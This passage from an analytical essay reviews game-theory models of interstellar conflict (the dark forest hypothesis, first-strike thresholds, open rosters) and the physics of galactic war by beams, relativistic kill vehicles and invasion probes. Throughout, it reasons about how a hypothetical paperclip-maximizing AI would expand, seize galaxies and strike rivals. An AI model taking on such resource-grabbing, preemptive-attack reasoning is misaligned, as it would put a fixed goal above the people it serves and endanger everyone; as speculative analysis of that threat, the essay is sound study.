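where K is the cost of the strike and M is the loss from extinction. The last term is tiny if extinction is far worse than the cost of a missile. With 90 percent weapons, a 10 percent fear of attack is then enough to justify striking, but with 30 percent weapons it takes a 70 percent fear.

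Game theorists call a choice *risk-dominant* if it is the better choice when the other side is equally likely to choose either option. In this game, striking is risk-dominant when strikes succeed more than half the time. If a share π of civilizations would strike no matter what, that threshold falls to (1 − π)/2. Ou proves that when each side has only a slightly noisy estimate of q, both make the risk-dominant choice, even though both would be better off at peace.

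This is a *Hobbesian trap*, in which each side attacks only because it fears the other will. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) applied the idea to contact with aliens in *A Game of Stars*. They question whether people could ever translate a message from beings with whom they share no context, and without translation neither side can reassure the other. They model first contact on a two-player game of the Cold War in which war is the risk-dominant outcome. Striking first would then be humanity's safer option, though they add that it might be premature to conclude that humanity should.

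The novel also claims that mutual fear escalates. A worries about B, then worries that B is worried about A, and so on. In the simplest version, each round of this reasoning raises the estimated chance of attack from r to π + (1 − π)r, where π is the chance that the other side is hostile. If π is 1 percent, the estimate passes 50 percent after about 70 rounds and approaches 100 percent. But that calculation assumes that the share of peaceful civilizations that shoot always equals the estimated chance of attack, so a 2 percent fear would make 2 percent of them shoot. Ou points out that nothing in the premises supports this. If all peaceful civilizations have 90 percent weapons and the same 10 percent threshold, a 1 percent chance of hostility makes none of them shoot, and the estimate stays at 1 percent. If the chance of hostility is 15 percent, they all shoot immediately.

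### Reasoning about the other side's reasoning

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) describes a simulation of two civilizations that plan by modeling each other. Each has a technology level that grows along an S-shaped curve, and each gets only a noisy view of the other's level. At each step, one civilization, picked at random, can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys the other civilization if it is weaker and within range. The attacker also takes a fixed penalty, which mainly represents moral reluctance. A "level 1" civilization assumes the other acts at random. A "level 2" civilization assumes the other is at level 1, and works out what the other believes and would choose.

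The most relevant experiments put a strong civilization next to a weak one that may soon overtake it. When attacking carries no penalty, the strong civilization always attacks. When the penalty for attacking is a tenth of the penalty for being destroyed, a strong civilization at level 1 attacks more often the surer it is that the other will overtake it, because it expects the other to act at random, which would be dangerous once the other is stronger. At level 2 it never attacks, because it works out that the other would gain nothing by attacking a civilization it had already overtaken.

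More reasoning led to peace, as long as each side knew what the other wanted. Kuusela and Roy then gave each side a 50 percent chance of facing an opponent that lost nothing by attacking. The strong level-2 civilization then attacked in up to 23 percent of trials when it was fairly sure of falling behind. That figure alone could be due to chance, because its margin of error was almost 25 percentage points, but the rates in the four neighboring settings were all between 14 and 23 percent. The effect is probably real, though its size is unclear, and it comes more from doubt about motives than from depth of reasoning.

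A maximizer has no moral reluctance, so it is close to the case in which attacking carries no penalty. If it were strong and a neighbor were catching up, the simulation suggests that it would attack every time. The neighbor would also be right to fear it, because a maximizer's motives would be clear to anyone who understood what it was. But the simulated civilizations know each other's locations, their attacks arrive instantly, and the stronger side always wins. Kuusela and Roy acknowledge that assuming known locations is clearly unrealistic.

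### Hiding is easier to justify than shooting

The dark forest hypothesis makes two claims, that civilizations hide and that they strike first, and these depend on different assumptions. Striking first makes sense only if strikes are reliable enough. Ou shows that hiding makes sense under much weaker assumptions. If broadcasting raises a civilization's chance of discovery by one in a thousand, and discovery raises its chance of destruction by ten percentage points, then broadcasting adds a one-in-ten-thousand risk of extinction. Hiding is better if avoiding that risk is worth more than the benefits of contact plus the resources needed to hide. A civilization that values survival above everything will hide even if hostile neighbors are rare.

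The case for hiding depends on how much worse extinction is than silence. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* weighs the possible gains from contact against the possible losses in a universe with both friendly and belligerent societies. In its model, the best strategy is to broadcast occasionally, at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the risk. That rate can be extremely low, but there are so many stars to aim at that some signals are still worth sending.

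Ou also ran two simulations. One has a hundred civilizations that pass their habits on to their successors. A tenth of them are hostile, and strikes succeed 70 percent of the time. In every run, the share of civilizations that broadcast fell from 70 percent to at most 5 percent. Striking on sight also died out, although the two-player formula favors it at that success rate. Most civilizations that get found in the simulation haven't noticed whoever found them, so striking them removes few real threats and may expose the attacker.

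In the other simulation, civilizations grow and choose their actions with Ou's formulas. Non-hostile civilizations struck 68 percent of the civilizations they found that were at least five times smaller, 1 percent of their equals in size and none that were larger. Only 13 percent of newcomers lived for 100 steps. Removing all the hostile civilizations made almost no difference, because strong civilizations struck weak ones as a precaution that took few resources. Strikes nearly stopped when each one took a hundred times as many resources. These are small simulations, but they suggest that being large can protect a civilization better than being hidden.

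### Survivors and witnesses

In *MAD with aliens* ("MAD" means mutual assured destruction), Korhonen (2013) uses Cold War history to answer the case for striking first. In 1954 a study group for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before its nuclear arsenal grew too dangerous. The reasoning resembles that of the dark forest: if war is inevitable and would be worse later, it is better to fight now. The United States held back, partly because no planner could guarantee stopping every Soviet bomb.

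An interstellar attacker would have even less information about its target. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbors would be about 200 light-years apart. A strike at nearly the speed of light would then arrive about 400 years after the light that prompted it left the target. The attacker might also misinterpret what it saw. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees sails off a modern seaside resort and decides that the locals are no match for a war galleon. A strong civilization might even build a decoy that looks like a weak one to find out which civilizations would attack it.

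Then there are survivors. At 1 percent growth a year, 5,000 of them would become 7 billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen gives a little over 700 years, which would take 2 percent growth.) And some other civilization might witness the attack and decide to remove so dangerous a neighbor. Korhonen combines these problems in one formula:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no witness)

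The four factors are the chances that the attacker has found every important target, that its weapons hit them, that the victim can never retaliate, and that no third party is able and willing to step in. An attacker that is 95 percent sure of each has an 18.5 percent chance of being punished, and one that is 90 percent sure has a 34 percent chance. The formula probably overstates the danger, because it treats the factors as independent and counts every failure as a punishment, even if the survivors prefer to stay hidden. Still, Korhonen notes that one study considered the threat of losing ten cities enough to deter the United States or Russia. Even the ten largest American cities hold only about 8 percent of the country's population.

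Korhonen's argument works best for attackers that live on one planet or a few. A maximizer with a thousand galaxies would hardly be affected if a victim retaliated by destroying one planet, or even a thousand. Korhonen also argues that nobody has reason to attack a civilization too weak ever to be a threat, since the attack wouldn't make them safer, but a maximizer would want the civilization's planets for wire. This kind of deterrence could therefore restrain a maximizer only from attacking rivals on its own scale, or from attacking where such rivals might be watching.

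Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that finding one civilization nearby would suggest there are many more we haven't seen. For example, if the expected number within 100 light-years is either 0.001 or 10, and we start out 99 percent sure of the lower figure, finding one neighbor should make us about 91 percent sure of the higher. They find this reassuring because if so many civilizations live close together and haven't destroyed each other, something must be keeping them from attacking. Both sides of a first contact could then expect restraint, which would remove the fear that drives each to strike first.

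The argument leaves open what restrains civilizations from attacking. If the neighbors are peaceful because they deter each other, a newcomer that nobody knows about may get no protection. The inference also holds only if enough time has passed for an attack to arrive. A young civilization that sees another young civilization 100 light-years away learns little from the fact that both are still alive.

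### What unseen civilizations do to the calculation

In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, the most general treatment of the choice, Dam (2026) asks what an agent should do about a neighbor it has located when it can't be sure it knows who else is nearby. Dam calls this situation an *open roster*. Dam examines sixteen earlier treatments, nine about civilizations and seven from the general theory of conflict. Ten assume that all the players are known. These include Kuusela and Roy's simulation, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's game, and a 2026 model by Kwan Hong Tan in which a civilization strikes once its belief that the other is hostile passes a fixed threshold. Dam chose the sixteen by judgment, so the count doesn't measure how common the assumption is across the whole field.

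The other six allow for unseen parties, but only in games with instant replies, in simulations or in informal arguments. One of them, *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026), includes a game in which many civilizations learn of a planet that they all want destroyed, but each would rather leave the job to someone else. According to Dam, the chance that at least one of them attacks approaches 1 − c/v as their number grows, where c is the cost of attacking and v is the benefit. If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, the chance approaches 90 percent. In another of Tan's 2026 papers, which simulates civilizations that come and go, a dark forest emerges under some conditions but not others. Chao Yu (2015) reasoned that a hunter who shoots a child may draw the attention of better hunters, and recommended hiding without shooting.

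Dam's own model rests on a few general premises:

- An agent can never be certain that it has found everyone in any region of space.
- No attack is certain to succeed.
- Nothing travels faster than light, so unseen agents can respond to an act only after a delay.
- Unseen agents may attack, help, or strike the neighbor themselves, and what they do may depend on what the agent does.
- The agent wants to keep its ability to make decisions for as long as possible.

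An agent can strike its neighbor, collaborate with it or do neither. Dam proves that when two or more steps follow the first, the agent can never *know* that striking is best, even if it knows everything about the neighbor, unless it has observed that every other course would destroy it. There could always be an unseen party whose reaction would make another course better.

Knowledge is a demanding standard, so Dam also asks when striking has the better expected outcome. Suppose a neighbor is known to be an aggressor and will attack at every later step. The agent has a 90 percent chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it, the aggressor's attacks succeed 99 percent of the time, and the agent's own strikes succeed 90 percent of the time. If nobody else is involved, the agent is certain to have the present step and has a 90 percent chance of reaching the next. Its chance of reaching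 the one after that is 73 percent if it strikes and 0.8 percent if it does nothing. These add up to 2.63 expected steps with a strike and 1.91 without, so striking adds 0.72 expected steps.

Now add an unseen party. In the worst case for striking, it kills the agent because of the strike, but would have protected the agent almost perfectly if the agent had done nothing. Over n later steps, that could make doing nothing better by almost a(n − 1) steps, where a is the agent's chance of lasting through a quiet step. If m is the advantage of striking when nobody else acts, then striking stays the better choice under every possible belief about the unseen parties only if the chance that any of them acts is at most

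m / (m + a(n − 1))

For two later steps, this is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.9), or 0.445. The table also gives longer horizons, and its last column applies the same formula to an agent that is much safer when nobody attacks it.

| Later steps | 90% safe per quiet step | 90% safe, and unseen parties never help | 99.9% safe per quiet step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 | 0.473 |
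| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 | 0.449 |

The threshold drops to 0.039 because the agent is fragile. An agent with a 10 percent chance of dying at each step can't expect to last more than about ten steps, however well its strike works. An ideal helper could keep it alive for all two hundred, so even a small chance of such a helper matters a great deal. A maximizer spread over thousands of galaxies would be closer to the last column, because little except rivals would endanger it. Its threshold would stay near 0.45 even over a long horizon.

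If the chance that an unseen party will act is above a threshold of 0.45, the agent needs some view of what that party would do before it can decide whether to strike. Striking may still be best at 60 percent if the agent thinks bystanders are as likely to reward a strike on an aggressor as to punish it. The same limit applies to arguments for restraint based only on the known neighbor. Dam shows that the threshold is below one half for every course when unseen parties may be close enough to reply in the next step. It would be higher if the nearest of them were farther away. For the aggressor over six later steps, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768 as the earliest possible reply moves from the first later step to the fifth.

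Unseen parties can also make a strike safer. In one of Dam's examples, a strong hidden attacker is about to hit the agent. When the agent strikes its neighbor, it also reveals itself to a weak attacker, which attacks first. The strong attacker is then less sure that the agent will still be there, so it uses its one attack elsewhere. The agent's expected survival is 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

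A maximizer couldn't settle whether to attack a known rival just by studying that rival. It would also have to estimate how likely it is that others would witness the attack and how they would react, and it could never finish looking for them. This gives some support to the argument that rivals would keep it thinking. But telescopes can do much of that search without much thought.

### A maximizer can't hide and still convert galaxies

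In the dark forest hypothesis, civilizations value survival above everything else. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, applies instrumental convergence to alien civilizations and expects them to seek both survival and resources. In a dark forest these goals conflict, because a civilization that hides has to leave most resources alone. Using the light of a whole galaxy would dim its stars and release the energy again as heat, which others could detect.

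A single-goal AI would choose resources over hiding, because it wants to survive only in order to make paperclips. Hiding might confine it to one star, while expanding could gain it about a million galaxies, or 10¹⁴ stars at the grabby model's average of 100 million per galaxy. Even if hidden hunters destroyed all but one in a million of the AIs that tried to expand, trying would still yield a hundred million times as many paperclips on average as hiding. An AI that maximizes the expected number of paperclips would therefore try to expand.

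The dark forest and fast expansion are hard to combine. The dark forest lasts only if the hunters destroy every expander early, while it still occupies a few stars. Once an expander holds many galaxies, everyone can see it and no single strike can remove it. To catch every expander in time, hunters would need to be almost everywhere, and Korhonen gives a reason to doubt that they are. A hostile civilization a billion years old would have had time to post automated sentinels at most stars, and would have been foolish to wait until its victims had technology. Earth showed signs of life long before it had radio, yet nobody has destroyed it. However, hunters that cared only about starships might have left Earth alone so far, and an expanding AI would be the first thing from Earth to provoke them.

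A civilization can strike first without hiding. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) contrasts the dark forest with the *Berserker* hypothesis, in which a civilization sends out probes to destroy possible enemies before they become dangerous. The paper is about civilizations that travel at nearly the speed of light, so their clocks run slower than the rest of the galaxy's. If a ship's clocks run a hundred times slower, a planet that takes a thousand years to go from its first engines to dangerous weapons does so in ten years of ship's time. According to the paper, this vulnerability is a strong motive either to hide or to send Berserkers. A visible maximizer could only send Berserkers, but its ordinary expansion would already prevent many rivals from emerging, because a planet it has turned into wire can't produce one.

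### Which version would take more thought?

A civilization that hides has less energy to think with. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. With the same machines, a hidden AI that used a millionth of this could do about a millionth as much computing as one that used all of it. That would still power about 2 × 10¹⁹ machines that each used 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Hiding would therefore greatly reduce the total amount of thinking in the universe, but a great deal could still happen around each hidden star.

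It isn't clear what the hidden AI would need to think about, though. Liu's two rules are to stay silent and to destroy whatever appears. A machine could follow both with a sensor, a weapon and a strict limit on waste heat. Designing such a system and avoiding decoys would take skill, but running it might not.

Thinking more about a rival is useful only if it might change the decision. Take Ou's game with 90 percent weapons, in which a maximizer should strike if the chance of attack is above 10 percent. Suppose it thinks that chance is equally likely to be 5 or 20 percent. The average is 12.5 percent, so it strikes and accepts a 9 percent risk of destruction. If it could find out which figure was right, it would wait at 5 percent, with a 4.5 percent risk of destruction, and strike at 20 percent, with a 9 percent risk. Its average risk would fall to 6.75 percent. That would raise its chance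 of survival by 2.25 percentage points, which is a lot for an AI with a million galaxies to lose. If the two possible figures had been 1 and 5 percent, it would have waited either way, so finding out which was right would not have improved its chance of survival.

A maximizer therefore needs to think most when some of its neighbors are dangerous, others aren't, and the right response depends on which is which. The problem also grows quickly with the number of neighbors. In Kuusela and Roy's method, a planner needs a separate set of simulations for each chain of "what A thinks B thinks." With eleven civilizations, that makes 111 sets at level 2 and 11,111 at level 4. A maximizer that expands in full view and ends up surrounded by equals would have far more of this work to do, and far more energy for it, than one that hides and attacks any civilization it detects.

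But much of the research depends on the premise that technology can leap ahead. In Kuusela and Roy's simulation, the strong civilization strikes because it fears that a rival will overtake it. Once both sides have reached *technological maturity*, when no useful inventions remain, neither can overtake the other by inventing something. A neighbor might still be hostile or hold more territory, but it could no longer turn from harmless to deadly while a message was on its way. In the grabby model, an AI from Earth wouldn't meet its first large neighbor for at least several hundred million years. Unless useful inventions take longer than that to run out, both sides would be mature before they met.

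## Can an attacker take a galaxy that is defended?

Two mature neighbors could distrust each other forever and still never fight, if taking the other's territory would always use up more resources than the territory is worth. A contest is *defense-dominant* when holding something requires far fewer resources than taking it. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that war between galaxies is defense-dominant. He warns that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about specifics, and some of his numbers do need correcting. Rob Wiblin brought the argument to a wider audience in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

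Millidge imagines one K3 civilization in the Milky Way and another, with about the same resources, in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Both have reached technological maturity, and neither has found a way around the known laws of physics. This setting favors the attacker, because most galaxies are much farther apart than these two. The attacker can send beams of light, fast projectiles, or ships that stop when they arrive.

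### Beams

A *Dyson sphere* is a swarm of solar collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. A K3 civilization would have billions of them and could use their power for lasers. Intergalactic space is so empty that nearly all the light would get across. Millidge supposes that the attacker could bring about 10³⁵ watts to bear on one spot, which is roughly 1 percent of the output of a galaxy like ours. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so this beam could do it in two milliseconds. (Millidge and Wiblin both say microseconds, which is a slip in the division.)

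Nobody would see the beam coming, because no warning can travel faster than light. But aiming it is hard, because the attacker's picture of the target is 2.5 million years old when it fires, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough for the attacker to hit them anyway, but a habitat with an engine can change course unpredictably.

Suppose a habitat changes its velocity by 1 meter per second just after emitting the light that the attacker will see. Five million years later, ignoring gravity, it is about 158 billion kilometers from where the attacker expects it, or 1,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. If the attacker spread all 10³⁵ watts over the disc of places where the habitat might be, the light there would still be about 900 times as strong as sunlight on Earth, and the habitat would burn. But if the change could be as large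 as 100 meters per second, about a hundredth of what a rocket needs to reach orbit around the Earth, the disc would have 10,000 times the area, and the light would be less than a tenth as strong as sunlight on Earth.

Millidge therefore recommends that the defender keep moving, with all large structures changing their orbits at random every few thousand years. He also suggests drawing the hydrogen out of the defender's stars (*starlifting*) and dividing it among billions of habitats, each with fuel for billions of years. Attacking such a civilization would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog." The defender should treat anything that can't move, such as machinery around the black hole at the galaxy's center, as expendable, because armor thick enough to withstand a long strike might use up several stars' worth of matter. Millidge also suggests sheltering behind a black hole. *Is space warfare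 really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of the essay's physics, objects that a black hole's gravity bends passing light inward and can focus it on whatever lies behind.

Millidge's largest error is about how narrow a beam can stay. All light spreads as it travels. At a distance L, the radius of the spot is about

r = 1.22 × λL/D

where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the laser's aperture, the opening or array that the light comes from. Millidge thinks that apertures thousands of kilometers wide could hit targets a few hundred kilometers across. With light of one micrometer and an aperture of 1,000 kilometers, the spot in the other galaxy would have a radius of about 29 million kilometers. To shrink that to 100 kilometers, the aperture would have to be about 290 million kilometers wide, or nearly twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. The essay's own figure for telescopes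 should have given this away. Millidge says that seeing details 1 kilometer across at this distance takes an array about 100 times as wide as the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the same formula governs both.

The correction makes attack harder than Millidge supposed, but not impossible. A Dyson sphere built at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be just wide enough to focus the beam. One whole face of the sphere would have to work as a single laser, with its parts aligned to within a fraction of a micrometer. Scattered mirrors can work for a telescope, but gaps between laser emitters would send most of the power outside the central spot. The wider beam could still destroy planets. If 10³⁵ watts were spread over a radius of 29 million kilometers, the Earth would receive enough energy to pull it apart in about half a day.

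The spreading of light hardly affects the defender, who fires at nearby targets. The 1,000-kilometer aperture that makes a huge spot in another galaxy makes one with a radius of only 1.3 meters one light-hour away. The laser is therefore an excellent weapon against anything that arrives from Andromeda, even though it is nearly useless against a small target there.

### Relativistic kill vehicles

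A *relativistic kill vehicle*, or RKV, is a projectile that destroys its target by hitting it at a large fraction of light speed. One ton moving at 90 percent of light speed carries about 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules, as much as 28,000 megatons of TNT. An RKV can carry sensors and steer. Millidge expects it to survey the defender's galaxy during its last ten thousand to a hundred thousand years of flight, pick a target and follow it until they collide. A habitat that dodges beams by moving at random wouldn't escape an RKV that way.

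But light from the launch arrives before the RKV does. If the defender detects an RKV at a distance D, the time left before impact is

warning time = D/v − D/c

where v is the RKV's speed and c is the speed of light.

| Where the defender detects the RKV | 90% of light speed | 99% of light speed | 99.9999995% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, 2.5 million light-years away | 278,000 years | 25,000 years | 4.6 days |
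| 100,000 light-years away | 11,000 years | 1,000 years | 4.4 hours |
| 1 light-year away | 41 days | 3.7 days | 0.16 seconds |
| 1 light-hour away | 6.7 minutes | 36 seconds | 18 microseconds |

Sentries posted far out can't add to these times, because their messages also travel at the speed of light. But they can fire without waiting for orders.

The defender only has to make an RKV miss, because space is so empty that it will almost certainly hit nothing else. Lasers can blind the RKV's sensors and boil material off one side, which pushes it toward the other. If an RKV is one light-year from its target and moving at 90 percent of light speed, a sentry needs to change the RKV's sideways speed by only 3 millimeters per second to make it miss by 100 kilometers. The RKV can steer back, but it will run out of fuel long before the laser does.

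According to the anonymous critique, deflection takes a lot of energy, an estimated 10²⁰ joules to push a million-ton RKV aside during its last light-hour. Even if that estimate is right, launching the same RKV takes about 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much. The Sun gives off 10²⁰ joules in less than a millionth of a second.

The number of RKVs may be a bigger problem for the defender than their energy. With a galaxy's full output of about 10³⁷ watts, an attacker could launch almost a million one-ton RKVs per second at each of the defender's hundred billion stars. Millidge thinks the lasers around one star could deal with hundreds or thousands per second. At a thousand per second, an attacker could overwhelm a battery at every star with little more than a thousandth of its power. The defender would need many more than one battery per star, and would have to find every RKV before deflecting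 it.

Dust can stop some RKVs without being aimed. At 90 percent of light speed, a one-milligram grain hits with the energy of 28 tons of TNT. Putting one such grain on every square meter of a sphere around one star, at 1,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, would take about four times the mass of the Moon. Doing the same around the whole galaxy would take the mass of more than five million Suns. Millidge proposes dust minefields along the most likely routes of attack.

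Gas also helps to reveal an RKV, which an attacker would keep cold and dark for the crossing. Between galaxies, where there may be only about one atom per cubic meter, collisions with gas would heat each square meter of an RKV's front with about a tenth of a watt. In the disc of a galaxy, where there are about a million atoms per cubic meter, they would heat it with 120 kilowatts, enough to make it glow red. An RKV is therefore easiest to see once it enters the disc, when defenders have the least time to respond.

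An attacker could cut the warning time by sending a faster craft. The last column of the table shows an example from *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, a craft whose clocks run 10,000 times slower than those of the galaxy around it. It falls only about 0.15 seconds behind its own light per year of travel, so it would arrive from Andromeda less than five days after the defender saw it leave. But launching it takes 7,700 times as much energy per ton as launching an RKV at 90 percent of light speed, and it can barely turn. With a sideways thrust as strong as the Earth's gravity, it would shift by less than 50,000 kilometers in a year, while a habitat that changed its velocity by 1 kilometer per second would move more than 600 times as far. The defender could also put objects in its path. A 100-kilogram object would hit it with about as much energy as the asteroid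 that struck Chicxulub at the end of the age of dinosaurs. Such a weapon suits fixed targets, which the attacker can already hit with beams.

### Invasion fleets

Beams and RKVs can only destroy. An attacker that wants a galaxy's matter has to land something there, so it has to stop. It can launch a ship with lasers or magnets at home, but it has no such equipment at the other end. A ship that brakes with a rocket must bring its own fuel, plus the fuel to slow that fuel down. For each ton that comes to rest, the mass before braking is

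((1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c))^(c/2w) tons

where v is the ship's speed and w is the speed of its exhaust.

| Ship's speed | Exhaust at light speed (the theoretical limit) | Exhaust at half light speed | Exhaust at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1.7 tons | 3 tons | 243 tons |
| 90% of light speed | 4.4 tons | 19 tons | 2.5 million tons |
| 99% of light speed | 14 tons | 199 tons | 310 billion tons |

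Wiblin estimates that braking would roughly double the load, which is much too low for most of these ships. Even so, the need for fuel doesn't protect the defender. Accelerating 2.5 million tons to 90 percent of light speed takes only as much energy as the Sun gives off in three quarters of a second, and a K3 civilization has billions of suns. The critique adds that a ship could brake without fuel by dragging a magnetic sail through the thin gas around the galaxy.

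The greater danger for the ship is that the defender will see it brake. A slowing rocket points its exhaust at its destination, and a magnetic sail makes the gas around it glow. Millidge expects the braking of a large fleet to last thousands of years and to be obvious to anyone in the target galaxy, but this is less clear for a small ship. In *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), Millidge describes a *von Neumann probe*, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. It would carry a one-ton payload and 10 to 50 tons of shielding and other equipment. If a 50-ton probe slowed down over 1,000 years, it would give off about 180 gigawatts on average. That is about a twentieth of the world's electricity supply, and two thousand trillion times less than the Sun's output. Nearby telescopes could detect it, but the defender would need them all around its galaxy.

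Millidge expects most probes to fail even if nobody shoots at them, so he would send 100 or 1,000 to each galaxy. One survivor is enough, because it can make more. He thinks an invasion would also have to rely on a few probes surviving and multiplying. Beams and RKVs would wear down the defender's sensors for millions of years, until a few probes could settle in the gaps in coverage, use the wreckage as raw material and build lasers. Those lasers would fire across hundreds or thousands of light-years instead of millions, so they would hit far more often. The defender would have to keep finding each probe before it multiplied, while under bombardment.

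The attacker also has to fight with almost no current information about its target. RKVs traveling at 90 percent of light speed must leave 278,000 years before the first beams to arrive at the same time as them. The attack is a surprise only if nobody notices the RKVs during that time. After firing the beams, the attacker must wait five million years to see what they hit.

### Would a maximizer invade?

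Millidge concludes that beating a prepared defender would probably use up more resources than the defender's galaxy would provide. A paperclip maximizer that invaded its neighbor would end up with fewer paperclips than one that just used its own galaxy to make them. Wiblin agrees, and expects the universe to become a stable patchwork in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it.

The maximizer's decision comes down to whether

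pV > C

where p is its chance of winning, V is the number of paperclips it could make from the galaxy, and C is the number it gives up in order to fight. Millidge doesn't say how large the defender's advantage is. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker needs a hundred times as many resources as the defender has put into defense. If the defender has put in 1 percent of a galaxy, C is an entire galaxy of the same size, and even certain victory would gain the maximizer nothing. If the defender has put in a hundredth of that, a maximizer with a good chance of winning should attack.

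So the conclusion holds only for prepared defenders, as Millidge says. A civilization that kept its industry close to its stars could lose most of it to the first beams. Dispersal is slow, so it would have to begin before the attack. Lifting all of the Sun's matter out of its own gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 50 million years. That is less than a thousandth of what the Sun's hydrogen could yield by fusion, so a defender would have enough energy if it started early enough.

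Distance gives a young AI some protection while it prepares. If an AI began to spread from the Earth today, observers in Andromeda wouldn't see it for 2.5 million years, and nothing they sent could arrive for another 2.5 million. By then, the AI could have crossed the Milky Way many times at half the speed of light. An enemy could strike sooner only if it attacked planets just for having life on them. Millidge too takes the Earth's survival as some evidence that no such enemy is close.

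His second exception is an attacker that wants destruction for its own sake. An attacker that hated the other side enough could bombard it indefinitely with a small share of its output. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't feel such hatred, but it would be unusually vulnerable to a neighbor that did. Finished paperclips can't change course, so a beam could melt any that drift along predictable orbits. Most rivals would gain nothing from melting them, unless they could use the threat to extract a concession.

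The defender's advantage also shrinks inside a single galaxy. The area where a moving target might be grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 60 billion times smaller for enemies 10 light-years apart than for enemies in the Milky Way and Andromeda. At 10 light-years, a habitat that relied on changing its velocity by 1 meter per second would be destroyed, because a single star's power, spread over every place the habitat could be, would be nearly five times as intense as light at the surface of the Sun.

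Gwern's essay *Colder Wars* lists the features of the early Cold War that made a first strike compelling: attacks could come from everywhere at once, each was devastating, nobody could block them, and nobody could see them coming in time to act. Laser attacks from nearby stars have all four features against slow targets. Millidge still thinks that defense has a small advantage at this range. He expects short wars in galaxies that two expanding civilizations reach at about the same time, and little fighting once one has won. A maximizer would face such wars mainly at the edge of its territory.

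### How large is the defender's advantage?

Millidge assumes that the two sides are equally rich. The anonymous critique goes too far in calling the result circular for this reason, because attack could still have turned out to be easier than defense between equal sides. But real neighbors will often be unequal. Even with a hundredfold advantage for defense, a civilization with one galaxy can't hold out by force against a neighbor that can attack it with the resources of a thousand galaxies.

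The balance can also change as both sides grow richer together. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, raising both sides' investments helps the attacker when investments are low and the defender when they are high. On a thinly held border, a larger invading force can get through in more places. Once the defenders can cover the whole border, further growth on both sides makes the border harder to break through.

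A galaxy's border is a sphere with an area of about 126 billion square light-years, if its radius is 100,000 light-years. A million armed sentries would be about 350 light-years apart, so a small, dark probe could easily slip between them. A hundred billion sentries, one for each star in the galaxy, would be about a light-year apart. Even at a billion tons each, they would together weigh only a third more than the Moon. A K3 civilization is therefore probably rich enough to be in the range where growth favors the defender.

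Each extra layer of sentries would make an attack much harder. If each layer stops 90 percent of the probes that reach it, ten layers let through one in ten billion, and an eleventh forces the attacker to send ten times as many to get the same number through. This assumes that the layers fail independently. If all the sentries share a design and one trick can fool it, a hundred layers are no better than one. Looking for such tricks is one of the few parts of this defense that clearly requires original thought.

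Besides building sentries and lasers, a defender may have to give up its most efficient large structures, such as Dyson spheres, which may be easy to hit because they can't change course fast enough. Giving them up would reduce its output every year, even if nobody ever attacked. Millidge accepts this loss, along with slower communication between the scattered parts of a mind. Dispersal doesn't make a civilization invisible, either. As the critique points out, habitats that use the same amount of energy give off the same amount of waste heat however they are arranged. An approaching RKV could use that heat to look for targets.

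Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that there is perhaps an 80 percent chance that defense has the advantage in most respects. He gave this informal estimate in a discussion of a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether good values can survive competition, and he says that the dynamics of space combat are obviously unclear. He adds that precautions against aggressive rivals would make sense for as long as the question is open. Likewise, if a maximizer thought there was a 20 percent chance that its neighbors could take its galaxies, it would have reason to do a great deal of research to find out whether they could.

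### Weapons that need no aim

All these calculations assume that an attacker has to hit its targets one by one. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) discusses dangers that might spread through a galaxy by themselves, such as self-replicating machines and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. The most extreme is *vacuum decay*. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and if it isn't, a violent enough event might create a bubble of more stable space that would grow at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether anyone could trigger this.

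Stone argues that small risks add up when many independent groups can take them. If 100,000 civilizations each have a one-in-a-million chance per century of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent in the first century and 63 percent over a thousand years. Stone thinks that only an extremely widespread and effective system of government could prevent this.

Vacuum decay would reverse the usual balance between attack and defense. Greenblatt notes that an agent with few resources might be able to destroy everything unless somebody policed the danger everywhere. Because vacuum decay yields no resources, a paperclip maximizer and most of its rivals would have good reason to prevent it. The remaining risks are accidents, spite and threats that somebody carries out. A maximizer whose outposts all shared its goal would have less to fear from within than Stone's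 independent civilizations do. But it couldn't police its neighbors from millions of light-years away, and its sentries couldn't warn it in time because the bubble would arrive together with the warning.

Attackers could gain more from a way to make stars explode. A supernova releases about 10⁴⁴ joules in light and motion, as much as the Sun gives off in eight billion years. If a small device could set one off, the defender would lose its advantage in energy. No one knows how to build such a device, and most stars are too small to explode as supernovae by themselves. A defender that had already taken its largest stars apart would have removed the most obvious targets.

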